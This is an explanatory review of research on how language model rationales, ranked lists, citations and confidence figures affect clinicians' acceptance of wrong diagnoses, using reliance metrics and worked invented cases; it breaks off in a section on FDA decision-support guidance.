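# How language model explanations and stated uncertainty affect whether clinicians accept wrong diagnoses

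## How a model's diagnosis reaches a clinician and how wrong acceptance is measured

A language model, an AI system that produces text, can suggest a diagnosis from a description of a patient's symptoms, examination and test results. Clinicians increasingly ask for these suggestions. The model usually adds other material, such as written reasons, alternative diagnoses, citations, a confidence percentage or cautious wording. When the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician who reads it is often the last check before treatment begins. Researchers disagree about whether the added material makes clinicians more or less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

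Take an invented patient. A 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows changes typical of a heart attack. His blood pressure is much lower in the left arm than in the right. The correct diagnosis is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, but the model's answer is heart attack. The mistake is dangerous, because the blood thinners that treat a heart attack can worsen bleeding from a torn artery. The clinician might see the wrong answer in any of five forms:

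- a bare answer: "Acute heart attack."
- an answer with a rationale: "Acute heart attack. The pain began suddenly, the patient is a man over 60, and the ECG shows the pattern of a blocked coronary artery."
- a ranked list: "1. Acute heart attack. 2. Pulmonary embolism. 3. Pericarditis. 4. Aortic dissection. 5. Oesophageal spasm."
- an answer with a confidence figure: "Acute heart attack (confidence 85%)."
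- a hedged sentence: "This is possibly an acute heart attack, but I'm not sure."

A rationale is the written reasons a model gives for its diagnosis. It does not necessarily describe how the model reached the answer. A rationale that goes through the findings in order to reach one diagnosis is called step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. The invented rationale contains no false statements, but it misleads by leaving out the difference between the two arms, and a clinician would have to notice the omission. Some rationales also cite guidelines or papers, which may or may not support the diagnosis.

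The ranked list is a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. The first entry here is wrong but the fourth is correct, so the list's score depends on whether only the first entry counts or all of them do. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, scored lists both ways in an experiment with radiologists. The first entry from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was correct in 65% of 20 cases, and the correct diagnosis was among the five entries in 80%. The researchers treated the first entry as the model's diagnosis when judging whether a radiologist had followed it.

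A model can state its confidence as a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", or a hedge, which is wording that signals doubt, such as "possibly". The value of stated confidence to a clinician depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If it is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 diagnoses marked 85% are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. A well-calibrated model can still discriminate badly. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and prints "80%" beside every diagnosis, its calibration is perfect, but the figure doesn't help the clinician find the 20 mistakes.

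Most experiments show these outputs beside a vignette, a written patient case used to test diagnosis outside real care. But in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, a voice-based system gave suggestions during the consultation, while physicians were still gathering information. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, also from 2026, reports interviews with German trainees in general practice, who thought that working without colleagues nearby made language models more useful and unchecked acceptance more likely. Some said that fluent, plausible wording was a source of bias. One trainee said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it", while three recalled a case in which a model's output had put them at risk of being strongly influenced.

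Interviews capture attitudes. To find out whether clinicians accept wrong diagnoses, researchers have to look at the diagnoses they write down.

### Why average accuracy hides the question

Suppose three doctors read the invented case and all three give heart attack as their final diagnosis. Dr Amin had diagnosed aortic dissection and changed her mind after seeing the model's answer. Dr Berg had thought it was a heart attack from the start. Dr Costa had suspected a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and switched to the model's suggestion.

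All three cases count as wrong acceptance because the clinician's final diagnosis matches the model's wrong one. Only Dr Amin made a harmful switch, giving up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Dr Costa switched from one wrong diagnosis to another, and the model may only have confirmed Dr Berg's existing error. In a helpful switch, a clinician gives up a wrong diagnosis for the model's correct one.

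Average accuracy, the share of final diagnoses that are right, does not distinguish these histories, because one helpful switch and one harmful switch cancel out. It is still a very common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 16 reported it. The review had already excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people changed their answers, because none of these measures shows whether people followed the right advice.

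How often people follow a model does not show how often they accept its wrong recommendations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) give the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. People who follow it two-thirds of the time reach 100% accuracy if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but only 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

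### Two rates and a worked example

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that keep the two kinds of switch apart. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. In the terms of diagnosis:

relative AI reliance = helpful switches ÷ cases where the clinician was at first wrong and the model was right

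relative self-reliance = correct diagnoses kept ÷ cases where the clinician was at first right and the model was wrong

Each rate runs from 0 to 1, and a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. When clinicians can only keep a correct diagnosis or adopt the model's wrong one, the rate of harmful switches is 1 minus relative self-reliance. A relative self-reliance of 0.75 then means that clinicians abandoned a quarter of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted.

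Neither rate counts cases in which the clinician and the model agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first human answer and the advice are the same. Both rates therefore leave out Dr Berg's case. They also leave out Dr Costa's, because her first answer and the model's were both wrong. Leaving out cases like hers matters more in diagnosis than in a yes-or-no task, because a clinician can switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, and that can change the treatment.

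An invented set of 100 cases shows what the rates add. The model is right in 80 cases. Clinicians working alone are right in 70: 58 of the 80 the model gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. The model could therefore correct the clinician in 22 cases and mislead a clinician who was right in 12. In the remaining 8, both start out wrong. Clinicians then see the same model answers through one of two displays, P or E. Display P produces 11 helpful switches and 3 harmful ones, while display E produces 15 helpful switches and 7 harmful ones. No other change affects whether a diagnosis is right.

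| | Cases | Correct at the end, display P | Correct at the end, display E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model both right at first | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Clinician wrong, model right | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| Clinician right, model wrong | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Both wrong at first | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 78 | 78 |
| Relative AI reliance | | 11 ÷ 22 = 50% | 15 ÷ 22 = 68% |
| Relative self-reliance | | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 5 ÷ 12 = 42% |

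Displays E and P both raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, but they change clinicians' diagnoses in different ways, which a study reporting only accuracy would not show. Display E led clinicians to abandon seven correct diagnoses, compared with three for display P, but it also led them to correct four more of their own mistakes. Which display a hospital should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

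Clinicians can even score higher on accuracy by always copying the model, which is the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. A clinician who did this would make all 22 helpful switches and all 12 harmful ones, and would finish with 80 correct diagnoses, more than clinicians reach with either display. Their relative self-reliance would be zero. According to Schemmer and colleagues, human judgement improves on the AI alone only when the correct answers that people keep against bad advice outnumber the good corrections they reject. Clinicians keep 9 correct answers and reject 11 good corrections under display P, and keep 5 and reject 7 under display E. Under both displays, they therefore finish with two fewer correct diagnoses than the model alone.

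The two rates can change independently in real data, though the clearest demonstrations are not medical. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, lay people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% among those shown these words and 29.6% among the rest, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (69.5% against 71.9%, a gap well within chance). Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its good advice and worse at resisting its bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a general, non-clinical study of human-AI decisions, found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone,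 and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The size of both effects was uncertain, and the estimated fall in self-reliance ranged from 1 to 25 percent.

### What different study designs can show

A before-and-after study uses a human-first order, in which the clinician records a diagnosis, sees the model's answer and then gives a final diagnosis. It is the only common design that lets researchers see directly whether clinicians change their diagnosis after seeing the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used some version of this design. However, 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so the method is better established than its results for clinicians.

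Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may treat advice differently if they have already worked on the problem themselves. Earlier research suggests that they accept bad advice less often, and they may also cling to their first answer when the advice is good. Human-first studies, which record a person's own answer before showing the model's, may therefore understate wrong acceptance in an AI-first setting, where the clinician reads the model's answer before making a diagnosis. In a consultation with a voice assistant, the clinician may have no settled first diagnosis to record.

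Clinicians can also change an answer on a second look without a model's help. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a 2026 study, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, the second time with a model's help. Without a comparison group that reconsiders the cases unaided, this kind of study cannot separate the effect of the model's advice from the effect of thinking again.

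Other studies collect only final answers, usually from separate groups that see different displays. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see a model's answer alone, a five-item list, step-by-step reasoning or no model output. Nobody gave an initial diagnosis, so the design avoids the distortions of a human-first order and is closer to ordinary AI-first use. However, it can't show whether a clinician changed their diagnosis after seeing the model's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues with the same limitation. Fifty physicians worked through complex vignettes, and their median reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. A gap that small could mean that the model rarely changed anyone's mind, but it could equally mean that its good and bad influences roughly balanced.

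When a study records only final answers, a match with the model's wrong diagnosis is weak evidence that the clinician followed the model. In the earlier example of 100 invented cases, the clinician and the model both began wrong in 8. Suppose that in 5 of those 8, the clinician had independently named the same wrong diagnosis as the model. If all eight clinicians keep their answers, a researcher who has only the final answers will count 8 wrong acceptances among the model's 20 errors under display P and 12 under display E. Five of the matches in each count would have happened anyway, so the resulting rates of 40% and 60% overstate how often clinicians followed bad advice.

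A control group without the model partly corrects the problem. On the same 20 cases, it would name the model's wrong diagnosis five times, and subtracting those five leaves the true three and seven. This works for averages if the groups are equally skilled and the model has not also led some clinicians to abandon the shared mistake, but it cannot identify who switched. Schemmer and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the missing first answers from the answers of people who solved the same cases unaided.

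Published studies often use terms that hide these differences. When Spitzer and colleagues report "adherence", they mean that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents reading breast images, scored a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. "Over-reliance" has two meanings in the literature that Raees and Papangelis surveyed. The older definition covers every final answer that matches wrong advice, including Dr Berg's, while Schemmer and colleagues count only people who were right at first and changed their answer. Percentages under the older definition will usually be larger, so the two are not directly comparable.

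### Automation bias, planted errors and natural errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. According to Sánchez, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, well before language models. Much of the concern about wrong diagnoses from language models draws on this work.

In a much-cited study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast imaging findings. The grade guides what happens next but is not itself a diagnosis, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had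 chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

The 11 inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The 11 moderately experienced readers graded 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and the 5 very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced readers were also the most inclined to follow a suggested grade that was too high.

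These large gaps are between readings of mammograms shown with right suggestions and readings of mammograms shown with wrong ones, not between aided and unaided readings of the same image. A gap of 60 percentage points therefore combines the harm of bad advice, the help of good advice, and any difference in difficulty between the images. Sánchez adds that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases errs far more often than those in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it does not measure how many correct readings they gave up.

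The 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows why unaided readings are useful for measuring automation bias. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. If the researchers had collected only the aided readings, they might have attributed the very experienced group's other 11 readings to automation bias, but the comparison with unaided readings shows that the false alarms had no net effect on that group.

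Planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, lets researchers choose which cases include wrong advice. It can also isolate the effect of an error if one group sees correct advice and another sees wrong advice on the same case. Sánchez describes a trial close to this design, in which 44 physicians received either unmodified suggestions from a language model or suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six vignettes. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

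Researchers can instead study the mistakes a model makes on its own. These natural errors have the content and wording that clinicians would meet in practice, and they can be studied in routine care. The 2019 Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 patients in whom ECG software, which is not a language model, had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Primary care physicians left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they should not have had, a kind of harm that vignette studies cannot show. But researchers cannot tell from the records what the physicians would have concluded without the printout, so the 36 are wrong acceptances but not necessarily harmful switches.

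Natural errors can also differ between output formats. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 produced a separate output for each format, and its leading diagnosis was wrong in 5 of the 20 cases as a bare answer, 7 as a ranked list and 4 with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists in different groups therefore faced partly different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot. Accurate models also give researchers few errors to study. If a model is right in 95 of 100 cases and clinicians alone solve three of the remaining five, every 100 cases offer only three chances to observe a clinician switching from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied both reliance rates to physicians shown citations, but had only 48 such chances in 736 decisions.

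Researchers can plant wrong diagnoses when a model makes too few errors to study, and they can show the same mistake in every display. But they also choose the wording themselves. If they print "90% confident" beside a wrong diagnosis, they can measure how clinicians respond to that combination, but not how often a real model would produce it.

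## The view that explanations make wrong diagnoses more convincing

A language model that gives a wrong diagnosis can nearly always supply reasons for it. Some researchers think these reasons make the error more harmful, because a clinician who would doubt a bare answer may believe one that comes with an argument. On this view, explanations make the model's answers more persuasive, which helps when the model is right but leads clinicians to accept more wrong diagnoses. The evidence covers written rationales, citations, and the highlighted words or image regions that older systems used as explanations.

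### How a rationale can argue for a wrong answer

In the invented case of the man with a torn aorta, the rationale left out the difference in blood pressure between his arms. A longer rationale might include it: "The lower pressure in the left arm suggests narrowed arteries, which makes coronary disease more likely." This sentence turns the best clue to the dissection into evidence for a heart attack. A clinician who checks it will still find nothing plainly false, because narrowed arteries can cause such a difference and often occur with coronary disease.

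A text written to support one diagnosis includes the findings that fit and reinterprets those that don't. The clinician compares it with the chart, confirms that the pain was sudden, that the patient is over 60 and that the ECG is abnormal, and feels reassured. But all three can also be true of a patient with a torn aorta, and the clinician has not gone back to the patient to look for findings that would distinguish the two diseases.

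In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (University of Copenhagen), Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how coherent and understandable it seems to people, from its faithfulness, or how closely it reflects the process that produced the answer. Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may give readers unjustified confidence. Faithfulness alone would not protect a clinician, because a faithful explanation of a bad inference still supports the wrong diagnosis, although it may make the bad step easier to find.

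In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues cite research on financial advice between peers, in which people explained correct answers more richly than wrong ones, and this helped accurate information spread. They argue that AI explanations lack this difference, particularly in medical diagnosis. If they are right, a clinician can learn little about whether a diagnosis is correct from the quality of the model's explanation.

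### The economic argument

Economists usually assume that extra information can't hurt people who weigh it properly, since they can always ignore it. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations can hurt readers who misjudge how reliable the source is. They tested this on 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year, though their draft sometimes refers to the students as physicians.

For each of 15 written cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in about 73% of cases, and divided the points again. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive advice with or without clinical reasons, and as either a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates, and students earned more when they put more points on the correct diagnosis.

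The researchers compared the students with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis the probability *p*, and an AI with accuracy *μ* then recommends it. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, the new probability should be:

*pμ* ÷ [*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*) ÷ 4]

An invented example shows why the assumed accuracy matters. A student reading the chest pain case assigns an 80% probability to aortic dissection and 5% to each of four alternatives, including heart attack. The AI suggests heart attack as the diagnosis.

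| Accuracy the student assumes the AI has | New probability of heart attack | New probability of dissection |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 36% | 54% |
| 79% | 44% | 47% |
| 88% | 61% | 33% |

A student who knows the AI's real accuracy should become less sure of dissection but still favour it. A student who overestimates that accuracy by 15 points will switch to the wrong diagnosis, even though their calculation is sound.

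Khanna and colleagues inverted the formula to estimate how accurate each student had, in effect, assumed the AI to be. When the advice was wrong, students behaved on average as if the AI were 75.8% accurate without an explanation and 79.2% accurate with one. When the advice was right, the figures were 83.9% and 88.2%. Explanations therefore increased the weight students gave to correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts.

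This benchmark treats an explanation as if it contained no evidence. But a sound clinical reason is evidence, so a student who reads one should move further towards the advice than a student who sees only a diagnosis. The extra movement towards correct advice is therefore not necessarily an error, though the movement towards wrong advice is harder to defend. When the advice was correct, explanations raised accuracy, measured as the share of points on the correct diagnosis, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the advice was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the AI was usually right, average accuracy over all cases still rose by about three percentage points.

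The draft gives three different sets of figures for these effects. Its main table lists a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, its abstract lists 4.3 and 4.6, and its text lists 6.0 and 4.4. The direction of each effect is the same in all three.

Students who began with the correct diagnosis put 79.9% of their points on it before seeing wrong advice. Afterwards, they put 35.7% on it if the advice came without an explanation and 21.3% if it came with one. The wrong advice alone therefore caused a drop about three times as large as the further drop from adding an explanation. Among students who began with a wrong diagnosis and then saw correct advice, explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%, a benefit almost as large as the harm explanations did to the students who had been right.

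Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy even when the AI gave its advice as probabilities, from 18.2% to 11.6%. When the AI named a single diagnosis, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high, which would help only if its high-confidence answers are reliably correct.

### Evidence from before language models

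Researchers worried about persuasive explanations long before chatbots could write them. In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) watched seven primary care practitioners diagnose balance disorders with a simulated decision support system, whose diagnoses and explanations they had written in advance. Four of the eight diagnoses were wrong, though each of these shared some symptoms or test results with the correct diagnosis. Four participants saw a full explanation listing the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, while three saw only the examination results.

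Participants accepted 11 of 15 wrong diagnoses with the full explanation and 7 of 12 with the shorter one. They also accepted 12 of 13 correct diagnoses with the full explanation and 9 of 12 with the shorter one. These counts are too small to establish an effect, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. One participant in the full-explanation group accepted everything. If that person had been in the other group and still accepted everything, participants would have accepted wrong diagnoses at a higher rate with the shorter explanation.

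The participants' comments are more useful than the counts because they show what people read into an explanation. There was no algorithm behind the answers, but a list of facts that the participants had typed in themselves was enough to make them imagine sound reasoning. One participant said "The system knows more than me" before accepting a wrong diagnosis. Another believed that an algorithm was linking the patient's details to the latest medical research, and a third thought that the system made decisions as clinicians do. Participants who saw only examination results complained that the system ignored the patient's history, and some rejected correct diagnoses. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), a later study of clinical decision support, compared four kinds of explanation and also concluded that explanations in general can introduce over-reliance.

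The best-known large experiment tested online workers rather than clinicians. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked 1,626 workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, so that people could not do best by simply following the AI. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, using the same tone for wrong options as for correct ones.

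Those arguments for wrong options closely resemble the rationales that critics of medical AI worry about. On the LSAT questions and the beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out. On the beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's confidence without an explanation and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

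On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors on these reviews without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught participants to rely on it less. Participants also learned after every review whether their answer had been right, whereas a clinician may wait weeks to find out or may never find out.

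Newer evidence weakens the conclusion about the LSAT. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students in science and technology ten LSAT questions each with answers from ChatGPT-5, four of which were wrong. When the model was wrong, students chose the right answer in 27.5% of cases if they saw only its answer, and in 47.5% if they also saw its own written explanation. When it was right, they agreed with it in 62.5% of cases without the explanation and 89.2% with it. Explanations taken from Bansal and colleagues produced smaller gains on both measures.

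So explanations do not necessarily increase acceptance of both good and bad answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because they lay out the argument's structure for the reader to inspect. Written patient cases are also verbal problems, but each group in the study had only 20 students, none of them clinicians, and even with explanations the students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The main clinical evidence that written reasoning can help in this way comes from the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

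Jabbour and colleagues ran an important clinical trial before language models became widespread, and JAMA published it in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states assessed vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each was due to see nine vignettes: two without AI, three with a standard model, three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

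Without AI, 73.0% of these judgements were correct. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, which sometimes made its mistake visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which the model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density. The highlighted areas were outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

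The explanations in this trial did not undo the harm from the biased model, but there is no sign that they added to it. People often cite the trial as proof that explanations make errors worse, yet clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate with the biased model than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial also provides little evidence about persuasion by argument, because a highlighted X-ray only marks a location, and the clinician has to work out what it means. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, a language model wrote clinical reasons for its wrong diagnoses, and those reasons did add to the harm, although the readers were students.

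### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation ought to be a safeguard, since a doubtful clinician can check whether the source supports the model's answer. Chanda and colleagues studied this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after residency, and only three were still residents.

The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical sources, has a language model answer from the passages it finds, and displays the passages used. In the study with physicians, the model was Llama-4 Scout and the sources were dermatology guidelines and a textbook. The physicians saw a multiple-choice answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted and source names hidden. The model wrote no argument for its choice, so the physicians had to construct any argument from the passages to the answer themselves.

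Each physician answered 16 questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, abandoned 23 correct ones, and kept 498 correct answers and 105 wrong ones.

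According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 17 of the 23 reversals. In the other six, physicians dropped a correct answer that CORA had also given, so those reversals were not harmful switches. CORA was right in all 110 corrections.

Overall, the physicians' two reliance rates were nearly equal. They adopted 64.3% of the correct answers that could have helped them and kept 64.6% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. The rates were no longer similar when the researchers separated decisions in which the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer from those in which the physician saw no support.

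| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they perceived support for a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when they did not.

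Trusting a citation that seemed to support an answer was reasonable. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. When physicians saw no support, they kept 23 correct answers but missed 33 good corrections. However, they could not tell a citation that established the answer from one that only seemed to. The counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and in 46 of these the physician thought that a citation supported its answer.

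### Did the citations cause the switches?

The difference between 35% and 92% is large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases, because the 95% confidence intervals (17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%) do not overlap. The intervals are wide, however, and a handful of different decisions would change the percentages noticeably. The more serious doubt is whether supportive citations caused the difference, because the researchers relied on the physicians' own ratings instead of randomly assigning physicians to supportive or unsupportive citations.

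The physicians gave those ratings after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the wrong answer tempting may have seen more support for it in the passage, so the rating may partly be a result of having been persuaded. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this by reminding participants before every rating to judge the passage separately from the answer, which may help but cannot rule the problem out. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may also have been more likely both to see support in the passage and to switch.

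Some errors are also more believable than others. If a model confuses two forms of rosacea, a skin disease of the face, the textbook passages it finds will mention many features that the two forms share, so they will seem to support the wrong answer. But a physician could easily confuse the two forms without any passages. If the model instead names a disease that has little to do with the question, a fitting passage will be hard to find, and the physician will probably reject the answer anyway. Plausible mistakes would then come with better-looking citations and more harmful switches, even if the citations had no effect.

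The study did not include a group that saw the same wrong answers without citations, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It therefore gives no estimate of how many of the 15 physicians' answers would have stayed the same if CORA had shown only its choice. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts reported more trust in a language model's answers when they had citations, even randomly chosen ones. That suggests citations can persuade just by being there, but this work measured the trust lay people reported, not whether physicians changed a diagnosis.

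The questions also differed from ordinary diagnosis. They came from public collections of exam questions, and although the researchers gave extra weight to diagnosis and treatment, they included other types. The correct answer was always among the options on the screen, whereas a clinician with a real patient has to think of it. It is hard to know how this affected the result. Seeing the correct option may help people hold on to it, but an answer picked from a list may also be easier to give up than a diagnosis worked out from a patient's history. The physicians also had to rate every passage before they could move on, which probably made them read more closely than they would in a busy clinic.

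Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That holds if the exam's answer key is correct and up to date, which is reasonable to assume for most questions but not certain for all. They recommend an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or are merely relevant, and with no passages at all. Until someone runs it, their study is good evidence that physicians yielded to wrong answers that looked well supported, but weak evidence that hiding the citations would have stopped them.

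### More confidence without more accuracy

If explanations mainly persuade, people should become more confident in their answers without necessarily getting better at the task. Cohen and colleagues tested this with 27 master's students, who had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's choice, and again after seeing an explanation of that choice. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a different AI system.

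Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's choice, then stayed almost the same, at 48.8%, after they read the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then rose to 3.81, so the explanations left them slightly more confident but no more accurate. In a second experiment with 100 students and similar puzzles, those who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of its errors. Students who saw a probability for each option recovered from 37.5%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. These results contrast with the same researchers' findings on the LSAT, perhaps because readers have to turn a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes before they can check it. The experiments also used different models, so the type of puzzle may not fully explain the difference.

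Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students gives evidence closer to diagnosis. The students divided points among five diagnoses, and the researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the points were, from 0.2 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the confidence score from 0.840 to 0.886 and lowered accuracy. A doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, either of which might reveal the error.

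Most of the evidence from practising specialists concerns accuracy. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with highlighting that showed which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. The highlighting raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. For specialists, too, most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, but the explanation was a marked image, which cannot give reasons for a diagnosis as a written rationale can.

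## The view that written reasoning helps clinicians catch wrong diagnoses

On this view, clinicians who read a model's reasoning catch more wrong diagnoses because they can see where the model misread a finding. If a model answers only "Acute heart attack", the doctor treating the man with the torn aorta can either trust it or work through the case again. A rationale gives the doctor specific claims to check. Even the misleading rationale that attributes the lower pressure in the man's left arm to narrowed arteries points out a clue the doctor may have missed and offers an explanation the doctor can dispute.

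The argument is strongest when the reasoning is bad, because a false statement about the patient or a weak inference gives clinicians a reason to doubt the diagnosis that a bare answer would not. Sound reasoning can also persuade a clinician who doubts a correct diagnosis to accept it. If clinicians can tell good reasoning from bad, written reasoning should raise both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If it mainly persuades them to accept diagnoses, whether or not they are correct, relative AI reliance should rise and relative self-reliance should fall.

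### A US rule that depends on checking

US regulation relies on the same idea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which include much diagnostic software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software qualifies. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Professionals must also be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

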